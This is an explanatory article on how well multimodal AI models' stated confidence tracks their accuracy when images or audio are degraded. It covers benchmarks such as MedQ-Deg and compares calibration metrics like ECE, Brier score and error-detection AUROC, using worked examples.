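# Confidence calibration of multimodal models when their inputs are degraded

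## What it means for confidence to match accuracy

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes images, video or sound together with text and answers in text. The model may state its confidence in each answer as a percentage, or researchers can estimate it from the model's behaviour. Confidence calibration is the match between that confidence and how often the answers are right. It matters most when the input is poor, such as a dark photograph, a blurred scan or a noisy recording, because accuracy then tends to fall and anyone who relies on the model needs its confidence to fall too.

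In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) showed a photograph of a sheep to GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading version of GPT-4, and asked what was on the sheep. The correct answer is an ear tag. They then repeated the question at five increasing levels of Gaussian noise, which is random grain added to the pixels.

| Noise level | GPT-4V's answer | Stated confidence | Result |
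|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | Tag on the ear | 95% | Right |
| 1 | Ear tag | 100% | Right |
| 2 | Nothing unusual, only wool | 95% | Wrong |
| 3 | Nothing unusual, only wool | 100% | Wrong |
| 4 | A blue blanket or cover | 90% | Wrong |
| 5 | Image too distorted to tell | 30% | No answer |

The two right answers average 97.5% confidence and the three wrong ones 95%, so a user who saw only the percentages could not have told which were right. GPT-4V recognised that the image was unreadable only at the strongest noise, three steps after it first missed the tag. These results cover one photograph and one model, from a test of models available in 2024. Some other pictures in the same test gave better results. For example, Claude 3 Opus's confidence about the location of a photographed bridge in Kyoto fell from 90% to 60% as the blur increased.

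### How a model arrives at an answer and a confidence

Most multimodal models begin as language models, programs that extend a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers then attach an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure for LLaVA, an openly available model. The first stage trains only a connecting layer, which converts the encoder's output into the kind of numbers that the language model uses for words. The second stage trains the connecting layer and the language model together on instructions about images, while the encoder stays fixed.

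When a user submits the sheep photograph and the question, the language model therefore receives a single sequence that represents both the picture and the words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A noisy photograph goes through the same steps as a clear one. In this design no separate component measures image quality, so any drop in confidence has to come from what the network learned in training. Because the question mentions a sheep, the model can write a fluent and plausible sentence about wool without using the photograph.

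Researchers measure a model's confidence in several ways. Answer probability is the probability the model assigns to the words or option it outputs. Stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized confidence, is the number or label the model gives when asked how sure it is. Vote agreement is how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times. These measures can give different results.

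### Calibration and discrimination

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain calibration by example: out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. In general form, a model is perfectly calibrated if

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

A model is overconfident when its accuracy is lower than its confidence, and underconfident when its accuracy is higher. Calibration applies to groups of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong. Even a perfectly calibrated model will be wrong on one in twenty of the answers it gives at 95% confidence. The sheep example alone therefore cannot show that GPT-4V is miscalibrated. Researchers need to collect many answers given at similar confidence and count how many were right.

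Weather forecasters have long called this idea reliability, which the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research defines as the average agreement between forecast and observed values. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated over the year, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella on a particular day. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) note in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a machine learning model returning the overall frequency of each class for every input is likewise perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

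This forecaster lacks discrimination. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide to the field's methods, defines it as the ability to give an outcome a higher predicted frequency whenever that outcome occurs. Suppose a colleague forecasts a 90% chance of rain before every wet day and 60% before every dry one. Her forecasts separate wet days from dry ones perfectly, but her percentages are badly off, because it never rains on the days when she gives 60%. For a multimodal model, the outcome to predict is whether its own answer is right, and good discrimination means that right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones.

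Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. Zhu and Ebert, two specialists in forecast verification, write that a statistical correction can always enforce reliability after the fact. No such correction can improve resolution, a close relative of discrimination that concerns how well different forecasts separate days with different outcomes. With a year of records, anyone can convert the colleague's 90% into 100% and her 60% into zero. This cannot help the forecaster who gives 30% every day, because identical forecasts do not separate the days at all. Likewise, if a model attaches 95% to right and wrong answers alike, a correction can lower every figure to an accurate 60%, but it cannot show which answers to reject.

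Both ideas are measured against the chance level, which is the accuracy of blind guessing. It is 25% on a question with four options, 50% on a yes-or-no question and close to zero on an open question such as "What is on the sheep?" A model that scores 30% on four-option questions has therefore drawn very little from the images. If noise has wiped out everything relevant in an image and the model must still choose among four options, its confidence should be about 25% every time. This is the one situation in which nobody can do better than the forecaster who always gives the yearly average.

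### What should happen as the input worsens

A degradation is a change that makes an input worse, such as blur, noise, darkness or compression. Many papers call it corruption, and most apply it at severity levels on a fixed scale. A model can respond sensibly to a degraded input in two ways.

A model given degraded inputs can keep answering and lower its confidence in step with its accuracy. If a model is right on 90% of clear photographs, with an average confidence of 90%, and blur cuts its accuracy to 60%, its confidence should also average 60%. The model is then less useful but just as well calibrated. Ideally, according to Ovadia and colleagues, calibration stays as constant as possible as inputs drift away from the training data, so that users can allow for the growing uncertainty. Guo and colleagues give two examples of safeguards that are triggered only if the model's confidence falls: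 a car should rely more on its other sensors when braking if its obstacle detector is unsure, and an automated diagnosis with low confidence should go to a human doctor.

Lowering average confidence is not enough, because some blurred photographs remain easy to read while others lose the detail needed to answer the question. If a model gave every answer 60% confidence and 60% of its answers were correct, it would be calibrated, but its user could not use that confidence to tell which answers were likely to be wrong.

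A model can instead abstain, by refusing to answer or choosing a "cannot tell" option. Borszukovszki and colleagues regard refusal on a badly distorted image as desired behaviour. They count it as neither right nor wrong, so a model that refused every question would never be marked wrong. Whether refusal is the best response depends on what is left in the image. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer how networks represent images, leaves out the highest of five severity levels because the damage often obscures the object that the network has to recognise. Refusal is correct when the object is obscured, but it needlessly gives up an answer when the image is a lightly blurred photograph that a person could read at a glance.

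### From image classifiers to models that write

Concern about overconfidence in neural networks grew out of work on image classifiers, which sort each picture into one of a fixed list of classes and give every class a probability. In 2005, researchers found that neural networks were well calibrated on two-class problems. In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer LeNet, an old design, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy.

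They linked the change to larger networks and to weaker regularization, the constraints that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely, but did not claim to have proved a cause. In their explanation, training favors assigning high probability to the correct class. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, it can improve its training score further only by becoming more confident about them, and that confidence carries over to new pictures, on which it is less often right. In one of their training runs, the error on test pictures dropped from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that other studies have since corroborated some of these findings.

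Guo and colleagues also found that a simple remedy, temperature scaling, worked surprisingly well on most of their datasets. It rescales the network's raw scores by a single number, which researchers fit on examples held back from training. This changes the network's confidence but not which class scores highest. Guo and colleagues state that the method assumes the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution.

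Blurred and noisy pictures break that assumption, and *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a standard way of producing them. Its benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption, including camera noise, defocus, fog, frost and JPEG compression, to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large object-recognition dataset. Each type has five severity levels, ranging "from negligible to pulverizing". The benchmark scores classifiers on their errors and ignores their confidence. Newer classifiers made fewer errors on these pictures than older ones, but mostly because they made fewer errors on all pictures. The amount of accuracy lost to corruption barely changed between AlexNet and the much later ResNet.

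Ovadia and colleagues brought the two lines of work together in the same year. They applied 16 types of corruption at five levels to the test images for ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and compared several methods of estimating uncertainty. Calibration and accuracy both worsened as the shift increased, whatever the method. Temperature scaling did well on mild shifts, but its calibration error rose considerably as the shift grew. On a separate dataset of advertising clicks, it gave worse probabilities under shift than no correction. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, were the most robust to shift, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Good calibration on clean test data did not usually carry over to shifted data.

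Calibration is harder to measure in models that answer in free text. A classifier assigns one probability to each class, but GPT-4V can give the same correct answer as "tag on ear" or as a full sentence about the sheep, so the probability of one particular wording is a poor guide to whether its content is true. Borszukovszki and colleagues also had no access to the token probabilities of the three commercial models they tested, so they added to each question a request to "rate your confidence in your answer between 0 and 100%". The models generate this number as text too, and nothing in that process forces it to track their accuracy.

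Marking the answers also became laborious. Software can compare two class labels, but several different sentences may answer an open question equally well, so the three researchers checked more than 3,700 answers by hand. This is the main reason their largest set has only 36 questions. Multiple-choice questions avoid this work and have a known chance level, but they are less like ordinary use. One clear advantage of free text is that the model can decline to answer, whereas a standard classifier always has to pick a class.

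### The claim that confidence survives a collapse in accuracy

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) claim in *MedQ-Deg*, a benchmark of 24,894 questions on medical images, that today's multimodal models stay confident while degradation makes their accuracy collapse. They call this the "AI Dunning-Kruger Effect", after the tendency of people with limited ability to overestimate their competence. In their opening example, a model finds a liver lesion in a clean CT scan. When the scan contains the kind of artefacts that come from taking too few measurements, the model misses the lesion with similarly high confidence, although it is still visible. A doctor who trusted that confidence would have no reason to look again. Liu and colleagues tested 40 models and describe the effect as universal among them.

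"Collapse" is too strong a word for the fall in accuracy in most of the paper's own results. Averaged over all 40 models, accuracy was 36.6% on the degraded images, only 3.0 points lower than on the clean ones. Even if confidence had not changed at all, this would have added only three points to any existing gap between confidence and accuracy.

A model's confidence can far exceed its accuracy even when its inputs are not degraded. Chen and colleagues found that LLaVA-13B's confidence averaged 74% on a set of text-only exam questions, but it answered only 43% correctly, a gap of 31 points. A similar gap on blurred photographs would not by itself show that the blur caused it, so a fair test has to compare the same model on clean and degraded versions of the same inputs.

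Some evidence also suggests that confidence does respond to image quality. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to pictures of living things and measured uncertainty from answer probabilities and from how much repeated answers differed in meaning. Noisier pictures often produced more uncertainty, but for confidence to keep matching accuracy, uncertainty would have to rise as fast as the errors do, and this result alone doesn't show that it did.

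## Choosing and grading the degradation

Whether a model's uncertainty rises as fast as its errors depends partly on how researchers degrade its inputs. Light grain on the sheep photograph leaves the ear tag legible, so a well-calibrated model's confidence should hardly change. A black rectangle over the ear makes the tag impossible to read. Researchers therefore have to decide which kinds of damage to apply and how strongly, then check that the questions can still be answered.

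### Weakened, missing and contradictory inputs

Blur, noise and darkness weaken the evidence in an image without removing all of it, so a model's confidence should fall only as far as its accuracy does. How far accuracy falls depends on the question as well as the image. Heavy blur can make it impossible to count the birds on a wire while leaving no doubt that they are birds, so the model should be less confident when a user asks how many there are but stay confident when asked what they are.

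Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, build the expected fall into training. They show a model a clean and a corrupted version of the same image and penalize it unless

confidence on clean image − confidence on corrupted image ≥ m + αs,

where s is the severity from 0 to 1, m is a fixed margin, and α sets how much the required drop grows with severity. The rule makes sense on average, because accuracy usually falls as severity rises. It is wrong for the question of what is sitting on the wire. Blur has not made that question harder, and a model that obeyed the rule there would become underconfident.

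When a signal is missing, as with a blank image or a muted soundtrack, the right confidence depends on what the other inputs contain. A silent clip of someone slamming a door may still show what made the noise. If the remaining inputs don't help answer the question, confidence should drop to the chance level, or the model should say that it cannot tell. *Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests 14 models on questions that combine text, vision and audio, and separates missing inputs from weakened ones because removing a channel changes the task. It also compares each model's accuracy when a channel is missing and when it is damaged. A damaged channel can do more harm than a missing one, for instance when a half-legible sign looks like a different word. Confidence should then be lower with the damaged channel than with none.

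Researchers can also replace a signal with contradictory content, as in the benchmark OMD-Bench. For example, they might pair footage of a barking dog with the sound of a cat. Both may be perfectly clear, so the model can detect the problem only from their disagreement. High confidence in "dog" is right if the question is which animal is visible. If the question is which animal was in the room, and picture and sound are equally trustworthy, the model should not have much more than 50% confidence in either answer. If researchers instead swap the only relevant image for another clear one, the model has nothing to compare it with, so high confidence is reasonable. Marking its answer wrong against the original label is then a poor test of its calibration.

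### Which kinds of damage to apply

ImageNet-C set the usual method, which is to corrupt an existing test set with software. The original labels still apply, and any laboratory can produce the same kinds of damage. Cui and colleagues applied eight of ImageNet-C's corruption types to the pictures in mathematics and science questions. Using the same corruption types makes studies easier to compare, but Hendrycks and Dietterich chose those in ImageNet-C for photographs. Some, such as frost, do not occur in CT scans, and Liu and colleagues point out that benchmarks built on natural images miss faults such as the artefacts that a patient's movement causes in an MRI scan.

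The MedQ-Deg benchmark covers seven kinds of medical image: CT, MRI, X-ray, ultrasound, skin photographs, microscope slides of tissue, and endoscopy. It has 18 types of degradation in five families.

| Family | Examples | Degraded question-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution and blur | Low resolution, motion blur, air bubbles on a slide | 6,632 |
| Artefacts | Streaks from a CT scan taken over too few angles, ghosting in MRI | 5,322 |
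| Noise | Gaussian noise, low-dose CT noise | 3,796 |
| Motion | Image rotated or shifted | 2,992 |
| Intensity | Changed brightness, exposure or contrast | 1,846 |

These add up to 20,588. The full benchmark has 24,894 pairs, and the other 4,306 are probably the clean originals, though Liu and colleagues don't say so.

Several of the types imitate how a scanner works. To simulate a low-dose CT scan, for example, the software adds noise to the raw measurements that a scanner turns into an image, rather than to the finished image. For an accelerated MRI scan, it keeps only a fraction of the measurements, which produces the characteristic ghosts and folded-over edges.

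Other types remove almost no information. Rotation accounts for 2,718 pairs, about 13% of the degraded set, but a doctor can still read a rotated scan by tilting her head. If a model is less accurate on rotated images, the cause is more likely to be unfamiliarity with the angle than lost information. Noise makes the question harder for everyone, so a study that combines it with rotation mixes two different causes of error.

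### How many levels, and what they mean

A clean version and one degraded version are enough to show that confidence or accuracy changes. More levels are needed to show whether the change is gradual. ImageNet-C has five levels, and MedQ-Deg has two in addition to the clean image. Kang and colleagues use four, which they label 10, 30, 50 and 70.

On most such scales, a level is a software setting, so level 3 blur and level 3 fog may not remove the same amount of useful detail. Liu and colleagues instead based their levels on medical judgement. They showed three board-certified radiologists a continuous range of strengths for each type of damage. The radiologists marked the threshold at which the diagnostic features remain intact, which became level 1, and the threshold at which diagnosis is difficult but still feasible, which became level 2. Level 2 therefore means roughly the same thing to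 a doctor whether the damage is blur or noise.

The drawback is that the spacing between levels is no longer known. Liu and colleagues describe a "cliff effect" in accuracy, which fell by an average of 1.2 points at level 1 and 5.8 at level 2 across their 40 models. Much of this pattern follows from how the levels are defined. At level 1 the diagnostic features are by definition still present, so a small fall is expected, and the step to level 2 may be much larger. A better test for a cliff would use many levels of a physical quantity, such as the radiation dose of a CT scan.

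Severity levels are even harder to interpret when two inputs are damaged together. Kang and colleagues paired heavy visual noise with text that had words deleted. All 14 models were less accurate when the text damage was mild (level 30) than when it was heavy (level 70), so adding severity levels together is a poor way to predict how hard an input is. The models may rely more on text that looks nearly intact, but the experiment does not establish the reason.

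### Confirming that the question still has an answer

Liu and colleagues drew their questions from three existing medical benchmarks and removed duplicates. They gave each image three randomly chosen types of damage suited to its modality, at both levels, which yields up to six degraded versions of every question. The three radiologists then reviewed each version independently and discarded it if the damage had destroyed the features needed for the answer or if the text alone gave the answer away. A model that can answer from the text alone should not become less confident when the image gets worse, so keeping such questions would have made good calibration look like a failure to detect damage.

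The radiologists removed about 8.3% of the pairs in this way. This figure doesn't measure how often damage made a question unanswerable, because they also removed pairs with a poor original image, damage too faint to see at level 2, or a fault that does not occur in that kind of scan.

Filtering changes which questions remain, and the effect can be large. Kang and colleagues had annotators check 19,944 damaged images and sound clips and kept the 16,049 that people could still interpret. The share they kept shrank as severity rose:

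| Severity | Share kept |
|---|---|
| 10 | 95.6% |
| 30 | 87.1% |
| 50 | 75.3% |
| 70 | 63.9% |

For occlusion, which covers parts of the picture, annotators rejected 83% of the versions at the highest level. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 1.3 points of accuracy under this damage, but that figure covers only the one version in six that people could still make out. Under several conditions, models scored higher than on clean inputs. Kang and colleagues think this is most likely because the easier questions survived the filtering, and they treat the drops they measured on the four most heavily filtered types as a lower bound.

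The same bias would make a model look better calibrated than it is. If easy questions make up more of the severely degraded set, accuracy stays high there and the gap between confidence and accuracy looks small. Researchers can correct for this by recalculating clean accuracy and clean confidence on only the questions that remain at each level.

The rejected questions are also worth keeping because they are the only ones for which we know the right confidence in advance. If the text and options give no hint, it is the chance level. Reporting these questions separately would directly test whether a model's confidence reflects the loss of evidence.

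The results of such a test also depend on whether a model can decline to answer and how refusals are scored. MedQ-Deg instructs the model to output only a single letter and offers no "cannot tell" option. If a model refuses anyway, Liu and colleagues take the first capital letter in its response as its answer, and count the response as wrong if there is none. Applied literally, this rule would record a refusal that begins with "Cannot" as answer C. Kang and colleagues leave responses without a readable answer out of their accuracy figures but count them as wrong in their significance tests. A model that refuses more often as images get worse would therefore lose accuracy under Liu and colleagues' scoring but not in Kang and colleagues' accuracy figures.

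### Why a human baseline is needed

Agreement among radiologists that a question is still answerable does not show that they would answer it correctly. Latif and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Vision Language Corruption Robustness using Cross-Distribution & Prompted Denoisers*, had people answer multiple-choice questions after corrupting both the image and the wording of the question. The annotators answered about 80% of the questions correctly, with similar scores for counting, location, trick and common-sense questions. Latif and colleagues conclude that the corruption lowers even human accuracy by about 20 points and that a similar drop can be expected for models. This conclusion holds if the annotators would have answered nearly every clean question correctly. The 80% figure also cannot serve as a baseline for blurred images alone, because both the images and the text were corrupted.

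Comparing how much accuracy models and people lose is more informative than comparing their scores. Suppose that degrading a set of images lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 60% and people's from 95% to 80%. About 15 of the model's 30 lost points are then due to information the degradation removed, and the other 15 are due to the model's failure to use evidence that people could still use. Kang and colleagues made this comparison on questions that were still answerable after degradation and whose original answers were still defensible. The models lost 5.5 points more than people did in the weakest audio condition, and between 8.8 and 10.9 points more in the text, vision and combined conditions. Liu and colleagues report no accuracy for radiologists on degraded images, so the losses in MedQ-Deg cannot be split this way.

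When a model's accuracy falls, its confidence should fall too, even if people also find the degraded inputs harder. In the example above, a calibrated model should lower its average confidence by 30 points. The human baseline helps in deciding what to do next. Better training might recover the 15 points that people did not lose. For the rest, the necessary information may be missing from the image, in which case the useful response is to abstain or ask for a new scan. This division is approximate, because software can sometimes recover detail from a dark or grainy image that people cannot see.

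### Does simulated damage stand in for the real thing?

All the degradation in MedQ-Deg is synthetic. To check whether it resembles real degradation, Liu and colleagues compared 2,000 simulated images with 2,000 real degraded medical images they had collected.

They passed both sets through BiomedCLIP, a network trained to match biomedical images with their captions, and plotted the resulting features with t-SNE, a method that reduces high-dimensional data to a two-dimensional map. Within each imaging modality, real and simulated images overlapped heavily. This is weak evidence that the damage is realistic, because a network trained on captions may place two liver scans close together for both showing a liver, even if their grain or streaks differ. Clean scans would be a useful control, because if they overlapped with the real degraded images just as much, the plot could not be used to judge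 the damage.

They also ranked models by accuracy on mild and severe versions of the simulated and the real images. The order barely changed, apart from a few swaps between adjacent models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is some reassurance for a hospital that wants to know which model is likely to be most accurate on its poor scans.

The stable ranking gives the accuracy comparison some support outside the simulation, but it doesn't validate the confidence results. Suppose two models score 70% and 60% on simulated damage, and 55% and 45% on real damage, which is harsher. Their order is the same, but if the better model's confidence averages 75% on both sets, its overconfidence has grown from 5 points to 20. Liu and colleagues report no confidence measurements on the real images, so nothing outside the simulation supports the size of the gap they found between confidence and accuracy.

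### Pairing the questions and reporting the results

A paired design uses the same questions at every level of degradation, with the same answer options and correct answers. If the blurred and clean sets contained different questions, accuracy might fall only because the blurred set's questions were harder.

Pairing also gives more precise results from small samples. Suppose a model answers 205 of 273 questions correctly on clean images and 185 on noisy ones, a fall of 7.3 points. With a different set of 273 questions in each condition, the margin of error on that fall would be about ±7.5 points, so the fall could be due to chance. If both conditions use the same questions, and noise turns 30 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, the margin shrinks to about ±4.5 points. Kang and colleagues have 273 base questions and use paired tests for this reason. They also repeat each random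 type of damage up to three times, since noise or a covered patch can happen to fall on an important detail.

Pairing clean and degraded versions of the same image lets researchers check whether a model's confidence fell further on questions it got right on the clean image but wrong on the degraded one than on questions it still got right. Averages cannot show this. If confidence fell equally on both, the model responded to the look of the image without distinguishing the answers that the damage affected.

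Results also need separate figures for each type and severity of degradation. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash lost an average of only 3.0 points across seven types of visual damage at the highest severity, but it lost 15.6 points under noise and none under lower resolution or overexposure. MedQ-Deg reports a smaller spread, with average losses of 2.0 points for changes in intensity and 5.4 for artefacts. Cui and colleagues report results by severity, but they apply one of eight corruptions at random to each image, so the figure for each level combines all eight.

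The choice of categories to average over can also change the reported accuracy. On MedQ-Deg's degraded images, models average 36.6% when six skills are weighted equally, although 13,206 of the questions concern clinical understanding and only 148 concern treatment. The same models average 58.8% across the five families of damage.

Averaging across types of damage can also hide a dangerous gap in confidence. If a model is overconfident by 5 points on nine types and by 55 points on a tenth, its average overconfidence is 10 points. A clinic whose only scanner produces the tenth type would face the 55-point gap on its affected scans.

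## Computing the gap between confidence and accuracy

The choice of formula, like the choice of averages, can hide a gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers have at least six ways to compare the two, and a model can look well calibrated on one and useless on another. All six use two numbers for each answer, a confidence c between 0 and 1 and a mark y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

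Two hypothetical models show how the measures differ. Each answers the same 100 questions twice, getting 90 right with clean images and 40 right with degraded ones. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.90. Model B gives 0.95 to every right answer and 0.60 to every wrong one. No real model separates its answers this neatly, but the extreme case simplifies the arithmetic.

### Calibration shift

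The simplest measure subtracts accuracy from average confidence:

calibration shift = mean confidence − accuracy

A positive value means the model is overconfident on average, and a negative value means it is underconfident. Liu and colleagues use this formula in MedQ-Deg and derive confidence from repeated answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the same formula from psychology and calls the result overconfidence.

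On clean images, Model A's shift is 0.90 − 0.90 = 0. On degraded images, it is 0.90 − 0.40 = +0.50. Model B has a confidence of 0.95 on 90 of the clean images and 0.60 on the other 10, so its average confidence is 0.915 and its shift is 0.915 − 0.90 = +0.015. On degraded images, its average confidence is 0.74 and its shift is 0.74 − 0.40 = +0.34.

The name is misleading, because a calibration "shift" is the gap at one severity level and not a change from one level to another. Researchers therefore have to report the change separately:

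change in calibration shift = fall in accuracy − fall in mean confidence

Both invented models lose 0.50 in accuracy. Model A's confidence stays the same, so its shift grows by 0.50. Model B's confidence falls by 0.175, so its shift grows by 0.325.

The same calculation can be applied to published results. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 on questions about video, sound and text, first with all three inputs showing the same thing, then with two of them showing something else. The model's accuracy fell 26 points, from 96.5% to 70.5%, but its mean confidence fell only 1.2 points, from 99.7% to 98.5%. The calibration shift therefore rose from +3.2 points to +28.0.

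### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy among answers of similar confidence. Researchers sort the answers into bins, often ten of equal width, measure the gap in each bin and average the sizes of the gaps:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |confₖ − accₖ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₖ is the number in bin k, and confₖ and accₖ are the average confidence and the accuracy in that bin. An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence differs from accuracy by an average of 10 percentage points, in either direction.

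All of Model A's answers fall in one bin, so its ECE is that bin's gap, which is 0 on clean images and 0.50 on degraded ones. Model B's answers fall in two bins. On clean images, the 90 answers at 0.95 are all correct, a gap of 0.05, and the 10 answers at 0.60 are all wrong, a gap of 0.60. The ECE is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.105. On degraded images, the gaps are the same but the bins hold 40% and 60% of the answers, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.38.

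ECE can never be smaller than the absolute value of the calibration shift, because the sizes of several gaps always add up to at least the size of their sum:

Σₖ (nₖ/N) |confₖ − accₖ| ≥ |Σₖ (nₖ/N) (confₖ − accₖ)| = |mean confidence − accuracy|

ECE equals the gap between mean confidence and accuracy when the model is overconfident in every bin or underconfident in every bin. The two differ for Model B because it is underconfident when right and overconfident when wrong. ECE cannot be smaller than the gap, so if a paper reports a smaller ECE, its figures contain a mistake or describe different sets of answers.

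A real model has produced results close to Model A's. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, on 100 photographs of food with four possible answers each. On severely darkened versions its accuracy was 22%, but its stated confidence still averaged 0.87. The calibration shift is +0.65, and the reported ECE is 0.650.

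The reliability of these figures depends on how the answers are marked. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), dated one day later, reports 60% accuracy for the same model at the same level of darkness. Ferdous chose the prompt from a larger pilot and made sure to accept replies that gave only the name of a dish, and either change might explain part of the difference. If stated confidence stayed at 0.87, the shift would drop from +0.65 to +0.27.

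### Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and mark:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. A right answer given with 0.90 confidence adds 0.01 to the sum of squared errors and a wrong one adds 0.81, so confident errors raise the score sharply. A model that gave every answer 0.50 confidence would score 0.25.

Model A scores 0.09 on clean images and 0.49 on degraded ones. Model B scores 0.038 and 0.217. On the clean images the Brier score thus favours Model B, although Model A has the perfect ECE. If we group answers that share exactly the same confidence, we can split the score in two to see why:

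Brier score = Σₖ (nₖ/N) (confₖ − accₖ)² + Σₖ (nₖ/N) accₖ (1 − accₖ)

The first sum measures poor calibration. The second measures how thoroughly each group mixes right and wrong answers, so it is large when discrimination is poor. On degraded images, Model A's score of 0.49 consists of 0.25 from poor calibration and 0.24 from mixing. Model B's score of 0.217 comes entirely from poor calibration, because each of its groups is entirely right or entirely wrong. Lowering Model A's confidence to 0.40, which matches its accuracy, would remove the 0.25, but the remaining 0.24 would still be worse than Model B's uncorrected score.

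The Brier score is harder to compare across severity levels because it depends on accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model that gives every answer the same confidence scores 0.09 at 90% accuracy, 0.24 at 40% and about 0.17 at 22%. Its score can therefore get worse and then better as images deteriorate, even though its calibration stays perfect.

### Error-detection AUROC

Error-detection AUROC measures discrimination alone. It takes every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer and counts how often the right answer has the higher confidence, with half a point for a tie:

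AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

A value of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and random confidence would give 0.5. On clean images, 90 right and 10 wrong answers make 900 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Model A has equal confidence in both answers in every pair, so its value is 0.5. Model B has higher confidence in the right answer in every pair, so its value is 1. Each model has the same value on the 2,400 pairs from degraded images.

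AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so it would still be 1.0 if Model B gave 0.95 to right answers and 0.94 to wrong ones. A user would learn almost nothing from reading those values. An AUROC of 1.0 shows that some threshold separates right answers from wrong ones, but not where that threshold is or whether the confidence values match the model's accuracy.

### Confident errors and deferral

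The overconfident error rate is the share of wrong answers whose confidence reaches a chosen threshold t:

overconfident error rate = wrong answers with c ≥ t / all wrong answers

With t at 0.80, the rate is 100% for Model A and 0% for Model B, on both clean and degraded images. If t were 0.50, Model B's rate would also be 100%, so researchers have to report the threshold and should choose it before looking at the results. The rate also doesn't show how many errors there are. Model A makes 10 confident errors on the clean images and 60 on the degraded ones, but its rate is 100% in both cases.

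A risk-coverage curve replaces the single threshold with all possible ones. Researchers rank the answers from most to least confident, keep the top part and defer the rest, for example to a person. Coverage is the share of questions that the model still answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers:

coverage = answers kept / all questions

risk = wrong answers kept / answers kept

On the degraded images, Model B's risk is zero up to a coverage of 40%, then rises to 60% as coverage expands to include the wrong answers. Model A's answers all have the same confidence, so it can only defer answers at random, and its risk stays at about 60% at every level of coverage. The area under the risk-coverage curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better.

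| | A, clean | B, clean | A, degraded | B, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Mean confidence | 0.90 | 0.915 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Calibration shift | 0 | +0.015 | +0.50 | +0.34 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.105 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.038 | 0.49 | 0.217 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Overconfident error rate (t = 0.80) | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Area under risk-coverage curve | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

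Model B is badly overconfident on the degraded images, but a clinic could still use its confidence scores to decide which answers to defer to staff. If staff checked every answer with confidence below 0.80, the model would answer 40 questions on its own, all correctly, and defer the 60 it would have got wrong. The same threshold works on the clean images, so staff could use it without knowing whether the images had deteriorated. Under the same rule, Model A would answer all 100 questions and get 60 wrong, yet a comparison based only on ECE on clean images would have favored Model A.

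The area under the curve also depends on accuracy, so a larger area on degraded images does not prove that confidence has become less informative. Model B ranks its answers perfectly on both sets, yet its area rises from 0.006 to 0.24 because the degraded set has more wrong answers to include at full coverage.

For a system in use, a single point on the curve often matters more than the area under it. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous set a threshold on answer probability so that each model would answer 90% of the clean photographs, then applied it unchanged to the degraded ones. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL, compressed to save memory, answered only 39% of the darkest photographs and got all of those right. The 2-billion-parameter version, compressed in the same way, answered 65% of the most overexposed photographs and got 18% of those wrong. The larger model's result is encouraging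 but rests on about 39 answers, so a 95% interval for its true error rate on such answers reaches 9%.

### When errors in opposite directions cancel

A calibration shift near zero can hide large calibration errors. If a model gives half its answers a confidence of 0.90 and the other half 0.50, and is right 70% of the time in both halves, its shift is zero but its ECE is 0.20. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) warns that ECE can mix over- and underconfidence without showing which is which. Reporting both figures shows the size of the errors and their net direction.

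Some papers combine ECE with a signed measure under another name. *Overconfidence is Key* (2024), a study of language and vision-language models, introduces a net calibration error that, unlike calibration shift, is positive when a model is underconfident.

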